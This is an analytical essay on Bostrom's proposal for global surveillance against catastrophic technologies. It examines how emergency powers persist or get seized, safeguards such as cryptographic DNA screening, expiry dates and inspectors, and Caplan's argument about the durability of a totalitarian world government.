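In *Accommodating emergencies*, the law professor Eric Posner challenges the idea that emergency restrictions on civil liberties outlast the emergency, asking what mechanism would keep them in place. *Executive Action*, a Washington Examiner review of his work with Adrian Vermeule, gives their alternative view that emergencies decay because the American constitutional system does not tolerate unconstrained power for long. The history of British identity cards fits both views. Parliament introduced the cards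 in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and by 1950 some 39 government agencies were using the records. Then a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman, the judges who heard his case criticised the police for routinely demanding it, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* (2020) reports that on 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. The government gave up that power in June but later declared further emergencies, and in 2022 it changed its justification from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine.

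Whether emergency powers fade after a crisis matters less if the danger never goes away. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when a defence appears or people lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable". A government watching for home-made plagues could truthfully say every year that the emergency was continuing. Posner and Vermeule's reassurance therefore applies much better to a two-year pause in AI development than to Bostrom's Panopticon.

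### Seizure

To seize a surveillance system, someone must gain command of it and then be obeyed by the people who run it. Gaining command can be legal. Hitler became chancellor by appointment in January 1933. After the Reichstag building burned four weeks later, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties, including the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Hermann Göring, who had taken over Prussia's interior ministry, turned the republic's political police there into the Gestapo, so the Nazis began with trained officers and existing files. The Gestapo's first chief, Rudolf Diels, had served in the old force.

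Voters, legislators and courts can stop a seizure before the new ruler has command. After that, stopping it depends mostly on the staff, because a usurper who took over the Panopticon would need most of its freedom officers to keep working. AI could replace many of them, leaving fewer people who could refuse.

Bostrom says that in some scenarios ubiquitous surveillance would have to be in place before a dangerous technology is invented. Under standby surveillance, a government builds the monitoring system in advance and keeps it mostly unused until an emergency. Bostrom calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever took office would only have to switch the system on.

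An emergency gives a leader both a reason to activate monitoring powers and a legal way to do so. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), an article on an earlier version of the work. They used V-Dem's ratings, which draw on more than 3,000 country experts, to identify 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They then combined these with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. The earlier version found a 59% increase, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

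The 75% is a relative increase, and the absolute risk may still be small. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), an emergency would raise it to 3.5%. The total risk over ten years would be 18% without an emergency and 30% with a continuous one.

The correlation in Lührmann and Rooney's study has several possible explanations. Emergency powers may help a leader dismantle democracy, but a leader who already means to do that has good reason to declare an emergency. An insurgency or a failed coup can damage a democracy with or without a declared emergency. The study's own example, Turkey, fits all three explanations. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdogan ruled by emergency decree, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

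In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Patrick Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic man-made events were. This is slight evidence that emergency powers don't cause decline by themselves, although governments may also claim narrower powers after a natural disaster. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

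Lawful procedure offers only partial protection. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. In many of the others, a leader could gain power without breaking a rule. Some leaders do not need to declare an emergency, so a count of declarations could miss them. The Israel Democracy Institute, for example, describes a stream of presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi as amounting to undeclared rule by decree.

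An emergency decree may matter less than the institutions that a frightened government builds. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways in which terrorism might weaken democracy: emergency powers, a repressive state apparatus and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the growth of the state and the damage to democratic politics matter most. If that is right, the gradual spread of monitoring powers is closely connected to their seizure, because a less cautious successor can use each new database or police power that a cautious government adds.

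### Courts and newspapers at world level

Americans learned about the telephone programme and ended it because the NSA did not control several of the institutions involved, and no single government could reach everyone involved. In July 2013 the *Guardian*'s editors in London, under pressure from the British government, destroyed computers that held Snowden's files. The paper kept reporting from New York, where the law protected it better, and Snowden found refuge in Russia. Under a world government that controlled publishing everywhere, neither the paper nor Snowden could have turned to another country for protection.

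Few existing courts could restrain a global inspectorate. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its authority, so a person wronged by the inspectorate could not sue there. The inspectorate's founders could give it a court of its own. Such a court could still be a real check, since American judges also belong to the government they restrain. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how little a court may do when it hears one side in secret.

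The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, suggests how a global security power behaves without a court and what can restrain it. In October 2001 a United Nations Security Council committee put him on a list of people suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or appeal to a judge at the United Nations. He sued in Europe, and in 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the regulation that applied the freeze to him, because it had denied him a fair hearing. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings, and the committee removed his name in 2012.

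Kadi needed 11 years, but he could go to court because the United Nations has no police or banks of its own. It depended on European governments to freeze his money, and European judges could stop them. A world inspectorate that relied on national police and data centres would face the same check. If it had its own officers and direct access to the data, a national court could rule against it but could not make it comply.

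## Rules and designs meant to keep surveillance limited and reversible

A world inspectorate beyond the reach of national courts would need limits written into its founding rules or built into its machines. Its designers might have to set those limits before anyone knew what danger the system was meant to guard against.

### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom argues for standby surveillance because a system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, on top of the time needed to win political support. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to start intense monitoring.

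Bostrom quotes an objection from Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant, and supposed that officials obeyed the law scrupulously for many years. The cameras would still be there when somebody worse took over, and by then they would be "difficult to dismantle". Years of good conduct would not prevent this, and might make people less watchful.

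Bostrom accepts that a standby surveillance system may make oppression more likely, but he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might still lower the overall risk by preventing a cruder one begun in a panic. This would work only if a panicking government left the careful system's limits in place. He also concedes that a system with good safeguards might inspire other governments to build copies without them.

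The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that wider surveillance, even if its builders meant well, could radicalise people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example is thin evidence for this claim. Doubling the number of such people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would also tip only about 8% of cases into disaster, by the arithmetic Bostrom uses for halving it. Ćirković proposes mapping dangerous technologies in advance, which might leave governments with fewer things to watch.

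### Structured transparency

Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties must consent before the system can operate, and each official sees only what a particular decision requires. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it more generally as enforcing rules, set beforehand, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. By contrast, a doorman checking a driving licence needs to know only whether the customer is old enough, but he also sees her name and everything else on the card.

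Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. There is also a copy problem, since nothing technical stops people who have a copy of the data from reusing it. A government can appoint an overseer to prevent misuse, but the overseer then sees the data too and must also be watched.

Cryptography can reduce all three problems. Suppose an inspectorate wants to know whether a laboratory has ordered DNA from a forbidden virus, without reading its other orders. The steps below simplify the method used by SecureDNA, a free screening service for companies that make DNA.

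1. Specialists cut the forbidden genome into short fragments, say 30 letters long. The supplier's software cuts each order into overlapping fragments of the same length, so an order of 3,000 letters produces 2,971 of them.
2. The software turns each fragment x into a number H(x), raises it to a random secret power r, and sends out H(x)^r. The random power hides the fragment from anyone who receives the result.
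3. Three keyholders in different countries have secret numbers a, b and c. Each in turn raises what arrives to the power of his or her own number, which gives H(x)^(rabc).
4. The supplier's software removes r, which leaves H(x)^(abc). The forbidden fragments have already gone through the same process, so a fragment y appears in the database as H(y)^(abc). If two codes match, the inspectorate receives an alert about that order. If none match, it learns nothing about what the laboratory bought.

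(The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible.)

Keyholders never see the orders, and none of them can run a search alone. The system still needs proof that the supplier submitted every order it filled, perhaps from a tamper-resistant log inside the synthesis machine. An auditor would also have to confirm that the test ran correctly. Trask and colleagues explain that cryptography can let the auditor do this without seeing the underlying data.

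The weakest point is control of the list of dangerous fragments. The list has to stay secret because it would help a terrorist, so the public could not tell if somebody added a harmless sequence from a rival country's vaccine to find out who was working on it. Apple faced a similar objection in 2021, when it proposed checking photographs bound for its iCloud storage against a coded database of known child abuse images. Apple's staff would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and the database would contain only images supplied by child-safety groups in at least two countries. Critics said that governments would press Apple to search for other pictures. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

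Requiring several parties to consent to a search helps only if they are independent. Suppose a search needs the consent of five keyholders, and a would-be tyrant has a 20% chance of winning over each one. If the five chances are independent, the tyrant succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If all five answer to one government, which the tyrant also has a 20% chance of winning over, the tyrant succeeds about once in five attempts.

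Adding keyholders also makes the system less reliable. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, a system that needs all five will be down for about 18 days a year, which is a long time for a system meant to stop a plague. Requiring any four of the five would cut this to about nine hours a year, but it would raise the tyrant's chance of success to about one in 150 if the keyholders are independent.

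DNA screening is a fairly easy case because the inspectors know exactly what they are looking for. The Panopticon's software would have to detect suspicious behaviour in a kitchen, which it couldn't do by checking against a list of forbidden fragments. Encrypted computation could in theory handle any such task, but Trask and colleagues note that one leading method needs a lot of computing power even for relatively simple ones. An officer would also have to check the alarms, and would see the whole kitchen when doing so.

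They describe their tools as "morally agnostic". A secret police force could use the same four steps to find everyone who had typed a banned slogan, and the cryptography would still protect the privacy of everyone who hadn't.

### Expiry dates

A power with an expiry date ends unless legislators agree to keep it, whereas most laws continue until legislators agree to end them. One American example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. According to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), it was meant to legalise a wiretapping programme that had begun after the attacks of 11 September.

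Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the court that approved the telephone-records programme reviewed the agencies' general rules once a year. If a target wrote to an American, the agencies could keep both people's messages, and the FBI could later search the collected messages for the American by name without a warrant.

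Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite serious abuses. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Locke Step, cites an April 2022 court opinion that documented more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In 2024 an amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote.

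In 2026 the expiry date finally took effect. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Congress had seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension in June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's pick, and it lapsed on 12 June, the day after Trump named a different permanent nominee, the prosecutor Jay Clayton. Sanchez feared that the wrong person would inherit a working system, and the expiry date let legislators withhold a power just as someone they distrusted was about to get it.

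Collection continued after the lapse because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets existing approvals run until they expire. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the end date as 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. It also reports that Clayton, by then the director, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Companies that refuse to hand over data risk fines of $250,000 a day.

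The lapse would have more effect after March, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Mother Jones points out that officials can also buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Supporters of Section 702 want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

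The yearly court review has been a weaker check than the expiry date. According to a WIRED report excerpted by Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the court objected in March 2026 to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals or records the law requires, but then approved another year of surveillance. The administration missed its own September deadline for releasing the ruling. The FBI's director says more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the filtered searches escaped both the audits and the official count, so a compliance rate based on logged searches would leave them out.

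Legislators could let Section 702 lapse partly because the immediate danger was small. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, called the lapse irresponsible but "clearly" not a horrific risk. If a week without surveillance might let somebody release a plague, legislators would probably renew the power under almost any leader.

### Inquiry and repeal

In January 1975 the United States Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church, after the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans at home. The Church Committee obtained secret files and questioned officials in public. It found that three companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for 30 years, and that the CIA had opened over 200,000 letters. It also found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter, which he took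 as urging him to kill himself.

Congress responded to the Church Committee's inquiry with permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and its court. But the Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone for the CIA's opening of Americans' mail. The inquiry also needed help from people who broke rules, such as the burglars who had exposed some of the FBI's work in 1971 by stealing files from one of its Pennsylvania offices. Senator Frank Church, who led the inquiry, doubted that oversight would be enough against a tyrant. He warned on television in 1975 that there would be "no place to hide" if a dictator took charge of the NSA's technology.

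Britain destroyed a surveillance database in 2011. A 2006 law had created a National Identity Register to hold fingerprints, addresses and a record of when officials checked a person's identity. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised to abolish it, formed a government in May 2010, and Parliament repealed the law that December. Two months later a minister helped feed the hard drives into an industrial shredder.

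Repeal was easy because the register was so new that only about 15,000 people had cards and few offices depended on the data. Far more government offices used Britain's wartime identity cards, which outlasted the war by nearly seven years. Repeal also does not stop a later government from trying again, and in September 2025 another British government announced a national digital identity scheme.

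### Inspectors without an army

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council. The inspectors cannot arrest anybody or force their way into a building, so a tyrant who captured the agency would learn secrets but could not use it to rule anyone.

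The same weakness lets a determined government cheat. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, and the inspectors left. Inspection has worked better with willing governments. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and then let the IAEA check its account.

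An agency like this suits weapons that take years and large facilities to make, because other countries have time to respond to a warning. It would therefore suit a treaty on large AI data centres better than Bostrom's home-made plague, which might spread before the inspectors could report it. Stopping the plague would require giving the watchers the power to enter buildings by force, which a tyrant could also use.

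### Citizens who watch back

The physicist and novelist David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that people should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them, an idea often called reciprocal transparency. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, so citizens can see who is being watched and by whom. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places, but not from police headquarters.

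Filming the police has sometimes helped hold officers to account. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. But in 1992 a California jury acquitted four officers on nearly every charge after seeing a video of them beating Rodney King, and it took a second, federal trial to convict two of them. In both cases the video was only evidence, and punishment depended on a court. The security researcher Bruce Schneier objects that mutual openness does not make people equal, because when a police officer and a citizen can see each other's records, only the officer has the power to arrest.

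Brin's scheme would also let anyone who watched a laboratory's footage learn to copy a weapon made there. Opening the monitoring stations to the public would create the same risk unless the software hid what the officers were looking at. A better way to apply his idea would be to publish the officers' searches and the reasons for them, with the dangerous details removed.

### Whether force overrides law and code

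The central objection to all these safeguards is that whoever commands the police and army can ignore them. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, is a clear example of a legal limit failing this way. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943.

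Code is harder to ignore than law, but only for data that already exist. If keyholders destroy their keys, no army can read the recordings those keys protected. But a ruler can threaten keyholders who still have their keys, or could bypass them by ordering engineers to send new software to every freedom tag. The tags would then upload video that the police could read. If the tags accept remote updates, this might take only days.

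Surveillance equipment that can collect only one kind of information protects people better than a promise to limit how more capable equipment is used. For example, a DNA screening machine has no camera or microphone, so no software update could make it record a conversation. A ruler who wanted to listen to people would have to build and install a new system, which could take years and would be hard to hide.

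Deleting data, or never collecting it, helps for a similar reason. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an unusually thorough population register that recorded people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews. Resistance fighters set fire to the Amsterdam registry in March 1943 but destroyed only part of its records.

| Safeguard | While courts and legislators are free | Once a ruler commands all the police |
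|---|---|---|
| Narrow equipment, deleted data | Prevents many kinds of misuse | Forces the ruler to build a new system |
| Several independent keyholders | Prevents searches that too few of them approve | Delays misuse until the ruler coerces them or changes the software |
| Expiry date or repeal | Ends the power, sometimes after a delay | Does almost nothing |
| Logs, inquiries, inspectors without force | Make misuse visible, often years late | Do almost nothing if the ruler can dismiss the investigators |
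| Citizens' cameras | Make misuse visible | May still warn people, if anyone dares to publish |

The right-hand column applies once a ruler has complete command, which nobody gains instantly. In July 1970 President Richard Nixon approved a plan, drafted by his aide Tom Huston, for burglaries, letter-opening and wider eavesdropping against radicals. Huston had warned in writing that some of this was illegal. J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924 and had used such methods himself, objected that his agency might get the blame, and said he would want the president's specific approval for illegal operations. Nixon withdrew the plan within days. Hoover was protecting himself and his agency rather than anyone's rights, but he had reason to object because the law made the orders dangerous to carry out.

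## Foreign rivals, and what changes under a world government

Even after a ruler controls the police and the courts, help may still come from abroad. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule, and foreign governments have sheltered the opponents of many other dictators. Bryan Caplan thinks foreign countries also change what a dictatorship's own officials believe. He fears world government mainly because it would leave no foreign countries.

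### Caplan's argument

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental". If such regimes always collapse quickly, he doubts that they count as a global catastrophic risk. If they fell through bad luck or avoidable mistakes, later rulers could learn from them and last much longer. He concludes that they could have lasted much longer than they did. His reasoning, in the chapter he wrote for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, goes roughly like this:

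1. Popular misery did not bring these regimes down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.
2. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. He fell because he started a war he could not win, and his generals had wanted a less aggressive policy. With more caution he would probably have ruled for life.
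3. Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended because new leaders would not go on paying its price in lives and wealth.
4. Officials at the highest levels had lost faith in the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw this most clearly, since they were the ones who travelled.
5. A regime can shut out the comparison by becoming a "hermit kingdom". It then cannot borrow ideas, so it falls behind, and foreign powers may eventually be able to remove it at little risk to themselves.
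6. Lasting rule therefore needs loyal successors, but keeping up with freer rivals exposes those successors to ideas that weaken their loyalty. If no freer country existed, rulers would not face this dilemma.

A world tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

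The argument could also hold with several totalitarian governments instead of one. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian empires divide the world, and all are so poor that none makes the others look bad. Caplan thinks secession would be the main danger to such an arrangement, because each additional country might liberalise.

### Six regimes

The dates and causes of ending support part of this account. (The lengths are rounded to the nearest year.)

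| Regime | In power | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | January 1933 to May 1945 | 12 years | Military defeat |
| Fascist Italy | October 1922 to July 1943 | 21 years | Allied invasion, after which the king dismissed Mussolini |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | April 1975 to January 1979 | 4 years | Vietnamese invasion |
| Soviet Union | November 1917 to December 1991 | 74 years | Reforms from the top, then the break-up of the country |
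| Maoist China | October 1949 to September 1976 | 27 years | Mao's death and his successors' change of course |
| North Korea | Since September 1948 | 78 years so far | Still in power |

Some of these entries are arguable. If Soviet totalitarianism ended with Stalin, it lasted 35 years. Mussolini called his state totalitarian, but the king kept the power to dismiss him and eventually used it. Caplan notes that the Nazi state tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war.

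Five endings in a combined 216 years of rule is a rate of 2.3% a year. If the endings were independent, the usual 95% range for the true rate would be about 0.75% to 5.4%. At the low rate, half of such regimes would last more than 90 years. At the high rate, half would be gone after 12. The range should be wider than this because Hitler and Mussolini lost the same war, so the endings were not all independent.

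Foreign armies caused three of the five endings. A world government would face no foreign armies, and excluding those three leaves two endings in 216 years, or about 0.9% a year. On Caplan's account, the Soviet and Chinese leaders might not have changed course if the rest of the world had been no freer, which would leave no endings. Even a record with no endings would not show that such regimes are nearly permanent. If the true rate were 1.4% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 216 years, and half of such regimes would still end within about 50 years.

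So the table gives good reason not to count the defeats of 1943, 1945 and 1979 as evidence about a regime that nobody could invade, but very little evidence about how long such a regime would last.

### How much the foreign example mattered

It is harder to check whether comparisons with other countries demoralised the party leaders than to check the dates. Mikhail Gorbachev fits Caplan's account best. He travelled in western Europe in the 1970s and in Canada in 1983, and later wrote that these visits made him wonder why Soviet people lived so much worse.

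The idea that totalitarian rulers loosen their control because they see better lives abroad doesn't fit Nikita Khrushchev and his colleagues well. They began releasing prisoners within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953. All of them had lived in fear of arrest, so they had an interest in ending the terror whatever they thought of life in America. A world tyrant's heirs would have the same interest.

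Deng Xiaoping had both foreign and domestic reasons for reform. He visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978 and admired what he saw. Mao had also purged him twice, and his eldest son never walked again after falling from a window while Red Guards were holding him. That winter, villagers in Xiaogang, in eastern China, secretly divided up their collective's land to have enough to eat, and they needed no foreign model to do it.

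Exposure to richer countries was not enough by itself to end communist rule. Officials in Vietnam and Cuba could see the West's wealth just as officials in Moscow could, but their parties stayed in power after 1991.

An essay from the Hoover Institution disputes that the Soviet collapse was accidental. It treats the war in Afghanistan, the Chernobyl disaster and Gorbachev as incidental causes, and concludes that the country collapsed because it was "inherently weak, unstable" and unable to withstand shocks that a healthy regime would survive. But the regime had survived much worse under Stalin, which supports Caplan's view. Both accounts may be partly right, because a weak state can hold together while its leaders are willing to kill on a large scale.

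The Soviet Union's economic weakness also mattered more because it had rivals. The CIA estimated that the country spent around 15% of its output on defence in the 1980s, largely to keep up with the much richer United States. A world government could run its economy just as badly without having to pay for an arms race.

### North Korea

North Korea comes closest to testing the hermit strategy. Its government keeps nearly everyone from travelling abroad or using the internet, and a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films in quantity. These restrictions suggest that its rulers see the foreign example as a threat. The regime has survived two successions from father to son, the loss of its Soviet patron and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. It has survived even though income per person in neighbouring South Korea is about 30 times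 higher, by the Bank of Korea's estimate.

Caplan expected freer neighbours to overwhelm a hermit kingdom in the long run, and 78 years may not be long enough to prove him wrong. Nuclear weapons weaken his argument, though. He assumed that a state that fell far enough behind would become easy to remove, but a few dozen warheads can make removing even a poor state extremely dangerous.

Foreign countries have also kept the North Korean regime in power. Chinese troops saved it from defeat in late 1950, and China still accounts for nearly all of its trade. A world government would have no foreign country to rescue it.

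The age of North Korea, the one survivor, is roughly what one would expect from luck, so it does not show that the Kims have discovered how to rule indefinitely. A regime with a 2.3% chance of ending each year has a 16% chance of lasting 78 years, and among six such regimes, the chance that at least one would last that long is about two in three. North Korea's survival does disprove the claim that totalitarian rule cannot outlive its founder while a freer and richer country exists next door.

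### Nowhere to go

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, is more concerned with ordinary people who want to leave than with officials who travel. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that emigration, which he calls "foot voting", gives people more power than elections do, because a family that moves abroad chooses which government it lives under, while a single vote almost never decides an election.

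Emigration can also bring a regime down. About 2.7 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In September 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans. Tens of thousands left, and the wall opened two months later. Their escape depended on Hungary making its own decision and West Germany taking them in, and under a world government there would be no foreign country to do either.

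Yet emigration sometimes helps a dictator, because his opponents leave. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail for Florida from the port of Mariel, many of them people he was glad to lose. Opponents of a world tyranny would have nowhere to go, which would make their lives worse but would not necessarily make their rulers more secure.

Somin admits that a world government might let people move more freely between regions than they can today. They could escape a bad provincial government, but not the central police. He also worries that, while nuclear weapons deter governments from attacking one another, a world government that owned all of them could threaten a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

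Neither Somin nor Caplan expects a world government to start as a tyranny. Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than today's divided world does, because one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to conquer the others. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expects countries to unite by consent or not at all. He thinks a world democracy would still have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, with no free country left as a "safety valve".

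In a Cato Institute essay, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year. He gives the risk over a century as 37%, but that is the chance that the democracy survives. The risk is 63%, so the error understates his case. The 1% is invented, and Somin thinks the real figure could be higher because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

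### Decay without competitors

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different worry about world government on his blog Overcoming Bias. As software and companies age, they tend to accumulate special cases and entrenched interests that make them harder to change, until something newer replaces them. Governments may decay similarly. A world government would have no competitors to replace it, so the decay could continue until it damaged civilisation as a whole. Hanson also fears that a single government could adopt a ruinous policy everywhere at once, whereas many governments would be unlikely to all make the same mistake together.

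Hanson's argument undermines Caplan's confidence that stagnation would help rulers stay in power. If institutions decay, the police and the party decay too, and a regime that tried to avoid all change would still get worse at governing. But it might survive for a long time, since there would be no stronger neighbour to take over.

A reader of Caplan's 2005 Econlib summary of his argument suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Pharaohs ruled Egypt, with interruptions, for nearly 3,000 years, but they came from about 30 dynasties, or roughly one a century. The form of government lasted far longer than any family's rule, and even Egypt had foreign conquerors.

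### Enemies as a source of unity

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that foreign rivals can strengthen a dictatorship as well as threaten it. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), they compare 20 autocracies that came out of violent social revolutions since 1900 with the other autocracies of the period. They estimate that 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest. If the chance of ending were the same every year, it would be about 1.1% a year for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others.

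Levitsky and Way's explanation begins with the revolutionaries' recklessness. New rulers seize property, attack religion or try to spread the revolution abroad, and their enemies respond with war. Levitsky and Way count four regimes that fell early to military defeat, in Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Cambodia in 1979 and Afghanistan in 2001, all small and exposed countries.

Revolutionary regimes that survive a war usually emerge with leaders who regard defection as treason and an army they built themselves and filled with party members. The war also gives them the chance to destroy rival parties, landowners and other independent centres of power. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way attributes the strength of the Soviet and Chinese systems to their founders' "reckless behavior in creating enemies".

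The opening example is the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin had ignored repeated warnings of a German attack, and he had purged 90% of his top officers a few years earlier. When the Germans destroyed much of his army within weeks, he withdrew to his country house. According to one account, he seemed to expect arrest when colleagues came to see him there. They did not arrest him, and he later admitted that any other government with such losses would have fallen.

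Levitsky and Way find that this unity among leaders weakens as threats recede and the founding generation dies, and that the party then has to rely on ambition and patronage to hold together. The police and the party's control of the army weaken much more slowly.

If they are right, a tyranny that grew out of a peaceful world government would lack an important source of strength, because it would have no founding war and no foreign army to make quarrelling leaders unite. It might resemble the revolutionary government of Bolivia, which moderated its programme to avoid a fight with powerful interests and fell to a military coup after 12 years. Another reader of Econlib had already made part of this argument in 2005, pointing out that a would-be world despot could not use an external enemy as an excuse for extraordinary powers.

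A surveillance regime created to stop engineered plagues would have an enemy from the start, even if that enemy were only a few unknown people with a laboratory. Its leaders could say that any split among them might let an attack through, and they might believe it. But a hidden terrorist is unlikely to unite them as strongly as an invading army, which would kill the whole leadership if it won.

World rulers might also invent enemies. Years after the Khmer Rouge fell, its foreign minister, Ieng Sary, acknowledged that the regime had made up conspiracies to justify its purges. Such inventions can help a leader get rid of colleagues, but the remaining colleagues may learn that loyalty will not protect them.

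Rebels would be weaker in a world state too. Foreign governments armed the opponents of the revolutionary regimes in Russia, Cuba and Mozambique, but a world state's opponents would have no foreign governments to arm them. The 71% figure also doesn't come from anything like a controlled experiment. Revolutionary leaders are unusually ideological, which may help their regimes last whether or not anyone attacks them.

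Foreign rivals can both raise and lower a regime's yearly chance of ending. Suppose, with invented figures, that foreign enemies account for 0.7% of that chance and power struggles among the leaders for 1%. If removing the enemies raised the risk from power struggles to 1.7%, the rulers would be no safer than before. A rise that large is plausible, since coups were the main cause of regime collapse during the Cold War, according to Levitsky and Way. But even the revolutionary regimes' rate of 1.1%, if it stayed constant, would give only about one chance in 90,000 of lasting 1,000 years. For a world tyranny to become permanent, the absence of rivals would also have to reduce the danger from insiders. Caplan argues that it would, because insiders would have no better example to look to, but Levitsky and Way's evidence suggests that it might increase the danger.

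### A treaty among rivals, or a single authority

Global rules do not by themselves remove foreign rivals, because each government under a treaty keeps its own army, police and borders. If one government turned its monitoring system against its own citizens, the others could still shelter exiles and publish what was happening, and would remain an example of something better. Researchers at MIRI have proposed this kind of agreement to halt advanced AI. The United States and China would lead it together, and both would keep their armies.

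A single authority, by contrast, has enough force of its own to make every member obey. One practical difference is whether a member can leave. Britain left the European Union in January 2020, and the union had no army to stop it. But when 11 southern states tried to leave the United States in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to keep them.

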